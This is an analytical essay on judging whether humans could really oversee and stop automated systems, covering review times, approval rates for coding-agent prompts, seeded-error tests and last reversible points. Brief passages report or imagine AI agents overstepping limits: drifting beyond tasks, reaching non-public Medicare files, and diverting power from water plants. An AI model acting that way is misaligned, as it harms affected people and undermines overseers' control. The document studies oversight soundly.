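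### Time per decision

A reviewer who approves 400 files in an eight-hour shift has an average of 72 seconds for each, even with no breaks or other work. If a proper reading takes five minutes, she can have read at most 96. This calculation requires only a roster, a file count and a fair estimate of the reading time, and it can disprove a claim that she reviewed every file.

A reviewer's average time per file can't show how she treated one particular file. If she reviewed 400 files in an eight-hour day and passed 380 of them in 15 seconds each, she had more than 19 minutes for each of the other 20. The investigator therefore needs to know how long she spent on the file that led to the harm, and to have some idea of why it did or didn't look routine.

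Sometimes the average review time is so short that its distribution hardly matters. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal documents from Cigna, a large American health insurer. According to the documents, its doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Software checked whether the diagnosis on each bill was one that Cigna accepted as grounds for the test or treatment. If it wasn't, a doctor signed the denial, usually in a batch. One former Cigna doctor said that 50 denials took "all of 10 seconds".

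Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but the best evidence that the doctors did not read the files is the procedure. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these cases. Reading the files could have changed the result. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a patient's vitamin D test because it considered the test medically unnecessary, although the test had confirmed a deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read the patient's record and found the test justified.

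Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. In a fuller reply that July, Cigna (2023) said the software only matched codes and did not use artificial intelligence. According to the company, the software applied to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, most claims it processed were paid automatically, and the denials made up less than 1 per cent of all the company's claims. Cigna also said the review did not deny anyone care, because it took place after treatment.

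The last point is a good one, because a denied claim can still be paid later, as the one for the vitamin D test was. The doctor's click was therefore not the last chance to prevent a lasting loss. But appeals offered limited protection, since Cigna itself estimated that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal. The rest of the reply explains why the doctors could work so fast but doesn't show that they exercised any judgement, and a doctor's signature adds no check if matching codes is enough to decide a claim.

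Companies may already hold the timing data an investigator needs. According to Managed Healthcare Executive, Debbie Day, a former Cigna medical director, alleged that a company dashboard logged how long doctors spent on their reviews and that their speed affected raises and bonuses. Cigna said it did not use the scores to track individual doctors.

The evidence on Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, is weaker, and the stakes are far higher. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, citing interviews with unnamed intelligence officers, that the army had used Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza for assassination. Longreads (2024) quotes an officer who said personnel often spent about "20 seconds" on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. Fortune (2024) reported that Lavender's list had at one point included as many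 as 37,000 people, but said it could not verify the officers' accounts.

The IDF, Israel's military, told the Guardian that it used no AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently.

Twenty seconds is enough to confirm a target's sex, so the length of the check matters less here than its content. A civilian man whom the system had wrongly marked would pass every time, even if the officer took an hour. Conversely, a 20-second approval could be harmless if an analyst had spent the previous day on the same file, as the directives seem to require. We can't tell from the directives whether analysts did this work, and the anonymous testimony doesn't establish how often they skipped it. The analysts' working records for particular targets could settle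 the question. If the officers' account is right, the causes are probably familiar. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests a mixture of automation bias, pressure to produce targets and fatigue.

Long review times can also be mistaken for care. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, although the proposed changes did not get smaller. Reviews came to take about three and a half times as long to complete, but reviewers wrote 22 per cent fewer comments on individual lines. The study's explanation is that the code waited longer in a queue and reviewers spent less time inspecting it.

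The extra approvals may reflect habit, but reviewers may also have learned which changes they could safely trust. They had not simply become more lenient, because approval of code written by people fell over the same period in the same projects. An investigator should therefore measure review time from when the operator opened a file, not from when it reached her queue, and look for traces of work such as documents opened, searches run and questions asked.

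### How often the operator refuses

A reviewer who sometimes says no has shown that she can refuse, but we can't tell how often she should have refused without knowing how often the system was wrong.

The largest published figures come from coding agents, which are AI programs that write and run software for a user. Many of them ask permission before they run a command. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests from Anthropic's agent, Claude Code. By August that year, the figure was 97 per cent, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026), which also reported that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presented for approval.

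A refusal rate of 3 per cent would be perfect if 3 per cent of the commands were bad and users refused exactly those. Most commands are probably harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges. The 39 per cent rate shows that users push back when the agent asks them about a plan, but plans also contain more to disagree with, including matters of taste. The gap between the two rates is consistent with Anthropic's view that many users approve commands by reflex, but it does not prove it.

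*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, since it may come from habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work. The requests can also make refusal unlikely. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 31 of the 290 reports examined involved prompts that showed a command but not its effects on the user's files. For example, a user who approves a command to run a file called "setup.py" permits whatever code that file contains. In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent act without asking for approval.

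An approval log can omit most of what a user permitted. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had at some point switched off approval prompts or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of its subscription plans have by default sent commands to an automated classifier instead of the user. If a log from such a session contains no human refusals, the most likely reason is that the agent never asked anyone. Users who prefer automatic approval may still supervise the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than less experienced users, but also interrupted the agent more often.

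Suppose an operator saw every case and never refused one. What we can infer about her from this depends on the number of cases *n*, the share *e* in which the system erred, and her catch rate *c*, the share of those errors that she would refuse. The chance that a given case contains an error and she refuses it is *e* × *c*. If the cases are independent, the chance that she refuses none of the errors is (1 − *e* × *c*)^*n*.

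If an operator reviews 3,000 cases with a known error rate of 1 per cent and catches one error in ten, the chance of no refusals is (1 − 0.01 × 0.10)^3000, or about 0.05. The chance is even lower for an operator who catches more errors, so if there were no refusals, the investigator can reject a catch rate above about 10 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. This does not rule out a catch rate of 5 per cent, which would produce no refusals about 22 per cent of the time.

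The conclusion changes completely with the error rate:

| Share of cases in which the system errs | Errors to expect in 3,000 cases | Catch rates that zero refusals rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | Above about 1% |
| 1% | 30 | Above about 10% |
| 0.2% | 6 | Above about 50% |
| 0.1% | 3 | Practically none |
| 0.01% | 0.3 | None |

On the bottom row, about 74 per cent of such runs would contain no errors, so even an operator who caught every error would refuse nothing in them. If we don't know the error rate, we can conclude from the record only that the error rate multiplied by the share of errors the operator refuses is probably below 0.1 per cent. That could describe a superb system with a superb operator or a poor system with an operator who approves everything.

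To find the error rate, someone has to re-examine a random sample of cases, including those nobody complained about. Ynetnews reports that Israeli intelligence concluded from random sampling that Lavender was 90 per cent accurate. If one marked name in ten was wrong, an officer who caught half the errors would have only about a one-in-twenty chance of approving 59 names in a row. At 20 seconds each, checking that many names would take about twenty minutes. A count of the names each officer struck off would therefore be strong evidence for or against the army.

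The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, but they often aren't. Suppose the 3,000 cases came in 30 batches of 100, and that one faulty rule makes a whole batch wrong. The operator either spots the rule or misses it, so she has 30 chances to refuse rather than 3,000. With the same 1 per cent error rate and 10 per cent catch rate, the chance of no refusals is about 97 per cent, so a record without refusals is almost no evidence of whether she would notice an error and refuse.

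An operator who sometimes refuses may still be careless. If her employer expects some refusals, she can reject every twentieth file without reading any. Her refusals are evidence of judgement only if she refuses wrong cases more often than right ones, so the investigator has to check a sample of both.

### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that someone places in the operator's normal work. The tester knows exactly how many there are, so the test doesn't depend on the unknown error rate. If an operator misses all 29 seeded errors, the investigator can reject a catch rate of 10 per cent or more at 95 per cent confidence. Without seeding, reaching the same conclusion required 3,000 ordinary cases and a known error rate.

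Anthropic reported a large test of this kind in August 2026. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

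With more than a thousand testers, the margin of error on the 13.6 per cent is only about two points either way. A larger concern is that the testers may not resemble people at work, since they had no code of their own to lose and were paid to get through a session. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing human approval with its own classifier. It was more cautious in an earlier post, where it said the classifier was not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on critical infrastructure. The classifier had missed 17 per cent of a small set of real cases in which the agent had overstepped.

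Other research gives some support to the doubt about paid testers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field, and the studies that found bias among such experts found much weaker effects. So if a paid tester approved a command that would delete a database, an engineer responsible for that database might well have refused it.

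Expertise does not remove the difficulty, though, because even a careful reviewer has little reason to doubt a system in a particular case when it is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studied people judging the answers of an AI that they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In one of its two studies, they had to consider the AI's arguments for both possible answers to each question. The paper concludes that helping such judges in a meaningful way is not trivial.

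The most useful seeded test for an investigator is one that the organisation ran before the event, on the same staff, at their usual pace and both early and late in their shifts. The seeded mistakes should resemble those the system really makes. An operator who spots a wildly implausible dose may still miss a plausible dose for the wrong patient, so a test that used only implausible doses would overstate how well she catches mistakes. Whoever runs the test also has to intercept any seeded action that the operator approves, because it could cause real harm. Tests run after an accident are less reliable because everyone is by then looking for mistakes.

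### Able to refuse, but unlikely to

An organisation under investigation may object that none of this bears on control, because people can have a power they would never use. On this view, the operator had control if her refusal would have worked, however many seeded errors she missed.

Some operators are able to stop a system but not disposed to do so promptly. For example, a crane supervisor might see a worker step under the load but finish his telephone call before reaching for a working stop switch.

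The objection is weaker when the job itself produces the disposition. The reviewer with 400 files could have read any one of them properly and refused it, but she could have read no more than 96 that way. If nothing marked the harmful file, her chance of reading it properly was at best about one in four. Her employer can truthfully say that she could have refused any one of the files, but it gave her a job in which anyone would miss most errors.

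An investigator can separate the disposition of the person in charge from what her position allowed by comparing her catch rate with that of alert, competent people given the same screen, workload and time. If they catch most of the errors and she catches none, she had the ability and did not use it. If hardly any of them do better, the organisation had put her in a position with little power to prevent errors. In the Volvo experiment, 55 of the 76 drivers avoided the object, so avoiding it was possible, but a manufacturer could not rely on every driver to do so.

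An investigator can establish that people could still have stopped a system without showing that they would have. Whether they would have matters when an organisation relies on its staff as a safeguard. For example, an insurer may tell a regulator that doctors check the software's denials, but a doctor who is free to overrule the software doesn't protect patients if she never looks at their files. It also matters in disputes about causes. If a stop switch was broken, its manufacturer may argue that the operator would not have pressed it anyway. Her record of missed errors might support that argument in a claim for damages, but it cannot show that anyone could have stopped the system with the broken switch.

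Assessing ability and disposition separately also helps investigators avoid blaming whoever was nearest to the failure. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a republished Financial Times column, uses the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a human who absorbs the blame when a complex automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs a collision. An investigator who has only one operator's figures may take a low catch rate for negligence. If other operators' rates are just as low, the investigator should question the people who set the workload and designed the screen.

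## Finding the last reversible point

If an effect became inevitable at 11:55, even an attentive operator who was ready to refuse at noon could not have prevented it. The last reversible point is easy to miss because it usually comes before any visible damage. For example, a car passes the point where it could still brake in time before it hits anyone.

### What makes an effect irreversible

An effect is irreversible when nobody can restore what it took away. The obstacle may be physical, informational, financial or legal, and some harms become irreversible only as they accumulate. The last reversible point differs for each of these kinds of irreversibility.

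Momentum, heat or pressure can still cause death, injury or destruction after someone orders a system to stop, so the last chance to prevent physical harm comes before the impact or explosion. When recovery is slow, that chance comes even earlier. Perez imagines an AI agent that diverts electricity to its own computing and shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants. If a restart takes four days and the country has three days of stored water, people will run short even if an engineer halts the agent the moment the plants stop.

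Informational harm happens when someone reads or copies data they should not have, and no command can make them forget it. In 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public Medicare files, and the access came to light only weeks later. The last reversible point was just before the agent obtained the files, so by the time of discovery no authority over the agent could have prevented the access. People could still have limited the damage if the contents had not spread, because deleting every copy would have kept them from anyone else. However, it is hard to show that no other copy exists, and harder after several weeks. An investigator should therefore treat access, copying and onward disclosure as separate effects, each with its own last reversible point.

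For financial and legal harm, the last reversible point depends on rules, so the investigator looks for it in a contract, a statute or a settlement timetable. A bank can cancel a transfer until it releases the money, and a homeowner can appeal against a repossession until the deadline. After that, other people have rights to the money or the house. Reversal may still be possible, but Perez describes unwinding a completed trade as slow, costly and incomplete.

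Cumulative harm builds up from many small effects, each of which someone could have corrected. Suppose software underpays a tenant's housing benefit by £20 a week. The agency can correct the error in any week, but after 26 weeks the tenant is £520 behind and her landlord evicts her, and repaying her then won't get her home back. The last reversible point is the last week in which a correction would still have prevented the eviction. No single underpayment looks serious enough to justify stopping the system, and Perez sees the same difficulty in AI assistants that drift beyond their task one reasonable step at a time. He cites an experiment in which a simple monitor detected about 95 per cent of such violations, on average 3.7 steps before they occurred. For such harm, it may be more useful to measure the intervention window in steps than in seconds.

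### Inevitable collision states

Robotics has a formal version of this idea. *Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) defines such a state as one from which a robot will eventually hit an obstacle whatever trajectory it follows. The definition accounts for how the robot and the obstacles can move, so it covers a robot that is still some distance from an obstacle but moving too fast to avoid it.

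The section *The region of inevitable collision* in LaValle's robotics textbook gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 kilometres an hour, two metres from a large wall. The vehicle cannot avoid hitting the wall. The region of states in which a collision is inevitable grows with speed. A vehicle that heads straight for the wall and can only brake, at 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), needs about half a metre to stop from 10 kilometres an hour and about 55 metres from 100, so ten times the speed makes the region a hundred times as deep.

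An investigator can adapt the definition by replacing the collision with the irreversible effect at issue, and the robot's trajectories with the actions people could have taken. The last reversible point has passed once none of those actions would prevent the effect.

One action that would have worked is enough to show that an effect was still preventable, so showing that it was inevitable means ruling out every action, including unusual ones such as swerving or cutting the power to a building. People can also lose the ability to prevent an effect while the machine still could. For example, a car's brakes may still be capable of preventing a crash when the person in the driving seat can no longer reach the pedal in time.

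The exact boundary is hard to find, even for engineers. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* notes that most approximations of the set of inevitable collision states, from which a robot can no longer avoid a collision, are either too cautious or fail to guarantee safety. In a crowd, there might be so many of these states that a cautious robot would keep stopping to wait. *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* therefore estimates the probability of a collision from each state and accounts for the fact that people may react to the robot.

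Unlike a robot, an investigator knows where everyone actually went. But a pedestrian might have walked differently if the car had braked or sounded its horn, so a reconstruction of what would have happened is also somewhat uncertain.

### A time budget

The working method starts from the harm and goes backwards. The investigator first names the harm precisely, then puts every relevant event on a single timeline, which requires clocks that agree. Two subtractions follow:

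- Last reversible point = time of harm − time the system needs to stop
- Latest moment to begin reacting = last reversible point − time the human needs to recognise, decide and act

The intervention window runs from the first usable warning to the latest moment the operator could begin reacting and still prevent irreversible effects. If the warning came after that moment, the window is negative and the operator could not have acted in time.

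The system's stopping time begins when the command reaches it and ends when the harm has been prevented. A slow communication link adds further delay. The operator's response time should come from measurements of people doing the same job with the same screen and workload. If the operator needs a supervisor's permission, the total time also has to include the telephone call.

Acting can take longer than recognising the danger and deciding what to do combined. When a train stalled on the Metropolitan Railway in 1898, the rule book Perez consulted required the guard to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and fix small explosive charges to the rail to warn the next driver. At four miles an hour, that walk takes about eleven minutes. If the next train was eight minutes behind, even a guard who understood the danger and set off immediately could not have covered the distance in time. As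 trains became faster, guards had to walk further, and railways eventually turned to radio, lineside telephones and a clip that sets the signals to danger.

### The Tempe crash

The budget can be worked through for the Uber test car whose backup driver was watching her phone. On the night of 18 March 2018, the car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained detailed data from the car. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) supports this timeline:

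| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | The car's radar first detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, about 74 metres from the point of impact |
| 1.2 | The system recognises that a collision is imminent and suppresses braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
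| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0.7 after impact | The operator brakes |

The system tracked the woman for more than four seconds without detecting the danger. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the record of her earlier positions each time the classification changed. It therefore could not determine that she was walking across the road.

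The following figures are calculated from the NTSB's data and are not NTSB findings. At 45 miles an hour the car covers 20.1 metres a second. With braking of 7 m/s² it needs *v*²/2*a*, or about 29 metres, to stop. Without braking it covers that distance in about 1.4 seconds, so the brakes must act at least that long before impact to stop the car short of the pedestrian. An operator who needs 1.5 seconds to recognise the danger, decide and press the pedal must begin reacting about 2.9 seconds before impact.

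This calculation assumes that the car holds its speed until the brakes act, that the brakes reach full force at once, and that stopping short is the only way to avoid the collision. The first assumption is slightly wrong, because the car had begun to slow for a planned turn and hit the woman at 39 miles an hour. The 1.5 seconds is also an assumption and may be too short, since people supervising automation tend to respond later than people who are driving. The 7 m/s² was Uber's limit on its own system's braking. A person could have braked harder, since police tests on that road put the car's average deceleration at 0.92 times gravity, or about 9 m/s².

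| Assumption about braking | Brakes must act | Operator needing 1.5 seconds must begin reacting |
|---|---|---|
| 9 m/s², as in the police tests | 1.1 seconds before impact | 2.6 seconds before impact |
| 7 m/s², Uber's limit for its system | 1.4 seconds before impact | 2.9 seconds before impact |
| The NTSB's allowance for stopping | About 2.1 seconds before impact | About 3.6 seconds before impact |

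The last row is more cautious because the NTSB subtracted the full 2.1 seconds the car would take to stop. A car that brakes steadily averages half its initial speed, so it could start braking later and still stop in time. On these figures, a driver who braked 2.1 seconds before impact would have stopped about 20 metres short.

The operator had a clear line of sight to the pedestrian from the moment the radar detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact. The NTSB judged that an attentive driver would have had the pedestrian in their normal field of view once the car left the curve, 3.9 seconds before impact. It did not assume that the operator should have noticed her earlier, because drivers in a curve do not usually look outside their lane. If the operator had to begin reacting 2.9 seconds before impact, the intervention window lasted one second counting from the end of the curve, or 2.7 seconds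 counting from the radar detection.

The operator was looking down until about one second before impact, when braking could no longer have prevented the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to detect the pedestrian and begin to respond, and would likely have avoided the crash or reduced its force. The operator had full authority to intervene, and touching the brake or the wheel would have disengaged the system immediately.

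The system's alert came too late for an operator to use. It sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, which was 2.7 seconds after an operator who needed 1.5 seconds to react would have had to start reacting. An investigator who saw only that the system had "alerted the operator before the collision" might mistake this for a usable warning.

The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, which was also too late for it to stop the car. Uber had limited both how hard the system could brake and how quickly braking could build up. Braking could increase by only 5 m/s² each second, so it took 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum. Under both limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 miles an hour, so the system had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. Uber had also designed the system to wait a second after recognising an emergency, because it feared that false alarms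 would cause violent manoeuvres and relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies.

Volvo had also fitted the car with a collision warning and an automatic emergency brake at the factory. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies said that the radars were likely to interfere with each other and that the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian moved. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. With no response from the driver, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

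Volvo had a stake in that result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But when Thatcham Research, a British research centre, recreated the crash on a closed course, a standard car of the same model either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB found that Uber had removed a layer of protection by switching off Volvo's system without replacing all of its functions.

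In the variations of Volvo's simulation where the car missed the woman, braking slowed it enough for her to walk clear. The car did not have to stop short of her to save her, so the last reversible point may have been somewhat later than the 1.4 seconds before impact given by the simple arithmetic. It was later still if the harm is defined as her death, since a collision at under 10 miles an hour is much less likely to kill. Volvo's warning would have helped less than its automatic braking. An operator who needed 1.5 seconds to respond would have braked one second before impact, and at 7 m/s² the car would have reached the woman's position at about 25 miles an hour.

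An automatic brake is a safeguard, though it does not give a person the power to stop the car. Volvo's was switched off and Uber's own system was not applying the brakes, so the operator was the only safeguard left during the last few seconds.

### How hindsight stretches the window

People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was, which psychologists call *hindsight bias*. This bias can make the intervention window seem longer than it was. An investigator who already knows what to look for can place the first warning too early. They also know the right response, so they can overlook the time the operator needed to find it and set the latest moment to begin reacting too late.

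The Tempe inquiry contains an example of the first error. Four days after the crash, a police officer drove the same car towards a colleague who stood near the pedestrian's path in similar dark clothes, and reported seeing her from 637 feet away, a distance the car would cover in almost ten seconds at 45 miles an hour. But the officer was driving at 5 miles an hour and knew that someone would be there. In the dashboard camera's recording, the pedestrian becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. The NTSB did not treat the video as a record of what the operator could have seen, because investigators who visited the road at night found it much better lit than it appeared on camera. Taken at face value, the officer's observation would give the operator a window of nearly seven seconds, while the video would give her none.

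US Airways Flight 1549 is the clearest example of the second error. On 15 January 2009, the Airbus A320 flew into a flock of geese soon after leaving LaGuardia airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain landed it on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later. Everyone on board survived, but the aircraft was damaged beyond repair, so it is reasonable to ask whether the crew could have returned to a runway.

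Investigators had pilots try to return to an airport in a flight simulator after losing thrust in both engines. According to the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), the pilots landed at an airport in eight of 15 usable runs after turning back as soon as the engines failed. In one run the pilot failed to reach an airport after waiting 35 seconds before turning, a delay meant to allow for the time a real crew would need to recognise how much thrust they had lost and decide what to do.

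The immediate turns reached a runway slightly more than half the time, but the simulator pilots knew beforehand that the engines would fail and that they were supposed to turn back. If an immediate turn only just worked, and the crew needed about 35 seconds to decide on it, they would have had to start deciding half a minute before they hit the birds. A single delayed run is weak evidence of exactly how much time the crew had, since another pilot might have managed with a delay of ten seconds. But it is enough to show that a time budget must include time to recognize the problem and decide what to do.

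A written procedure can hide the same mistake. Airbus had designed its checklist for a double engine failure above 20,000 feet, where pilots have many minutes to glide. Flight 1549 reached only about 3,060 feet, and its crew could not finish the first of the checklist's three parts. An airline that cited the checklist as proof that its pilots could handle such a failure would have to show they could complete it before reaching the ground.

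The captain also had to consider what would happen if an attempt to return to LaGuardia failed. He told investigators that turning back would have been an "irrevocable choice", because if he had then found that he could not reach the runway, he would have had nowhere else to land. Turning back would have made the last reversible point for the lives on board come earlier. An investigator who asks only whether the aircraft could have been saved may therefore blame the crew for not risking 155 lives on a return to the airport.

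A similar error is to treat a repair made after an accident as if it had been available at the time. Uber simulated the Tempe crash with software from September 2018 and reported that the new version would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact. This shows what a better system could have done, but nobody could have used that software when the crash happened in March 2018.

### Systems that need an orderly shutdown

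A system that takes longer to stop has an earlier last reversible point. An escalator's emergency button takes effect immediately, but a chemical plant may hold material under pressure, at high temperature or in the middle of a reaction. Perez explains that cutting the power without accounting for this can cause the runaway reaction or toxic release that the stop was supposed to prevent. Trained staff or automatic controls have to shut such a plant down in a set order, which he calls a *sequenced shutdown*.

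Suppose a reactor will burst at 2 p.m. and its operator needs five minutes to recognise the problem, decide and act. If a switch makes the reactor safe within ten seconds, she must begin reacting by about 1.55. If a safe shutdown takes 25 minutes, she must begin by 1.30. An alarm at 1.40 would leave her almost a quarter of an hour to begin reacting with the switch, but would come ten minutes too late with the shutdown.

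The investigator has to find the step in the shutdown that averts the named harm, because later steps may not matter for the time budget. If closing the feed valve eight minutes into the shutdown removes the danger of a burst, the operator has until 1.47 to start, even though the plant will take longer to cool. If there is no longer time for that step, an abrupt stop that releases some gas into an empty yard may still be better than an explosion. It counts as an available action if the operator knew about it and could carry it out.

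Getting permission can also add to the time people need to stop a system. California's refinery rules let any employee recommend a shutdown but leave the order to the qualified operator in charge, so the employee needs time to find and persuade the operator.

The window in which people could have intervened may start later than the first alarm. At DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms indicated high pressure in the equipment. Control room staff attributed the pressure to a common, long-standing problem with condensation in the pipes, but the cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical whose release killed four workers. The time of the first alarm is in the record, but an investigator would also have to ask whether anything about it differed from the alarms that staff had learned to associate with condensation.

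Stopping time ends only when the system reaches a safe state, where it can remain without causing further harm. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold it on their own, so it also depended on air brakes that needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive later caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, and just before 1 a.m. the train rolled into the town, derailed and killed 47 people. A timeline that ended when the train was parked would leave out the disaster and the hours in which someone could still have prevented it by setting more hand brakes.

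As Perez points out, halting an AI agent leaves in place the tasks it has already scheduled and the instructions it has already sent. The time needed to stop its effects therefore includes the time needed to find and cancel these.

### A new point at every trade

In the cases so far, a single event marks the harm, but a system can also cause harm through many separate events. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent unintended orders to the stock market for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Each order had its own last reversible point, the moment before another trader's order matched it, and the software passed many such points every second.

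Knight's loss built up over time, so the investigator has to ask how much of it people at the firm could still have prevented at each moment. If the loss had grown evenly, it would have increased by about 10 million dollars a minute. A stop after five minutes would then have prevented about 409 million dollars of it, and a stop after half an hour about 153 million. The actual loss did not grow evenly, because it also depended on the prices at which Knight later got rid of the shares. The investigator could use the firm's trading records to work out how it grew.

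The time available to stop the first trade is different from the time available to stop the rest. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the markets, found that Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated emails mentioning an error in about the hour and a half before trading opened at 9.30. If someone had read and understood them, the firm might have prevented the whole loss. But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them, so it is doubtful whether they count as a usable warning. The flood of unintended trades was a much clearer warning, but by then some of the loss had already happened.

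Acting early did not guarantee a smaller loss. In one attempted fix, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which caused those servers to also send unintended orders. The time budget for stopping a system should include time spent on a mistaken fix if a competent team would probably have tried it too.

### How much cost counts as irreversible

A critic can object that the last reversible point depends on what the investigator counts as irreversible. Knight could pay to undo its trades by buying and selling shares, a broken leg heals, and a government can rebuild a town. If any loss or injury counts as irreversible, the point comes at the first trade or bruise, but if only death and total destruction count, it comes much later. An investigator who wanted to clear or blame an operator could choose the definition that supported that conclusion.

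The objection is correct that someone has to choose a threshold and that the choice can't be calculated. But once the investigator has stated one, they can use evidence to find the last reversible point. Where several thresholds are reasonable, the investigator can calculate the point for each and report an interval. Assuming Knight's loss grew evenly, the last chance to keep it below 50 million dollars came about five minutes after trading opened, and the last chance to keep it below 200 million came after about 20. If staff could have halted the software after 12 minutes but no sooner, they could have kept the loss below 200 million dollars but not below 50 million. Readers can use that finding even if they disagree about which figure matters.

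The investigator should fix the thresholds before comparing them with the times of the warnings, so that they can't be chosen to support a preferred conclusion. Where possible, they should come from outside the dispute, such as from a trading firm's existing daily loss limit, a hospital's rule about how long a patient can safely go without a drug, or a law that defines when a data breach has occurred.

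Uncertain measurements also produce an interval. The investigator should report it separately from one produced by a disagreement about values, which better evidence cannot narrow. In the Tempe case, an operator who needed 1.5 seconds had to begin reacting between 2.6 and 3.6 seconds before impact, depending on the assumption about braking. The pedestrian came into an attentive driver's normal view 3.9 seconds before impact, and the system's alert sounded at 0.2 seconds. Under any braking assumption in that range, the operator could have stopped the car in time after seeing the pedestrian but not after hearing the alert. For an operator who needed 2.5 seconds, the interval would run from 3.6 to 4.6 seconds. The pedestrian came into view within that interval, so the investigator would have to report that the evidence does not show whether such an operator could have stopped in time.

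## Whether a stop command would have worked

A stop command given before the last reversible point prevents the harm only if it reaches whatever is causing the damage and the system is then safe to leave as it is. In the Tempe car, the command's path was short, because touching the brake would have disengaged the software. In other systems, the command has to pass through a telephone network, a server that checks passwords, and machinery that belongs to someone else.

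### From the button to a safe state

An investigator can split the path into five links and ask whether the command would have got through each one.

| Link | What has to happen | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The operator's action registers as a stop command | A phone app sends the word "stop" as an ordinary message |
| Transmission | The command reaches the system in time | The fault that caused the emergency has also cut the network |
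| Authorisation | The system accepts that this person may stop it | The supervisor's account expired last week |
| Execution | The harmful action ceases | The software finishes its queue of tasks first |
| Safe state | The system can stay halted without further harm | Stopping a pump lets a reactor overheat |

The danger of a broken line depends on the system's design. Perez describes a common arrangement in process plants, where a loss of power or signal moves the plant towards its safe state. If a digger cuts the cable there, the plant shuts down. But if the stop button has to send a signal along the cable, the cut disables the button, and staff may not notice until they need it. An investigator therefore has to find out what the system does when it loses the signal.

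Authorisation can also fail by letting the wrong person through. Perez cites an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Stricter identity checks would have helped, but every check takes time and can fail.

People easily mistake sending a command for the machine carrying it out. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a light on the control panel went out when the plant sent a relief valve the signal to close. The valve had stuck open, and it took the operators more than two hours to stop the leak. A screen that reads "stopped" may likewise show only that a command was sent, so the investigator needs evidence of the command's effect, such as the position of the valve or the time of the last payment.

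### An ability nobody has used

If nobody used the stop command, the system's owner can only claim that it would have worked. The command's ability to stop the system is what philosophers call a *disposition*. A glass is fragile even if nothing has struck it, and it seems natural to define its fragility as the fact that it would break if struck.

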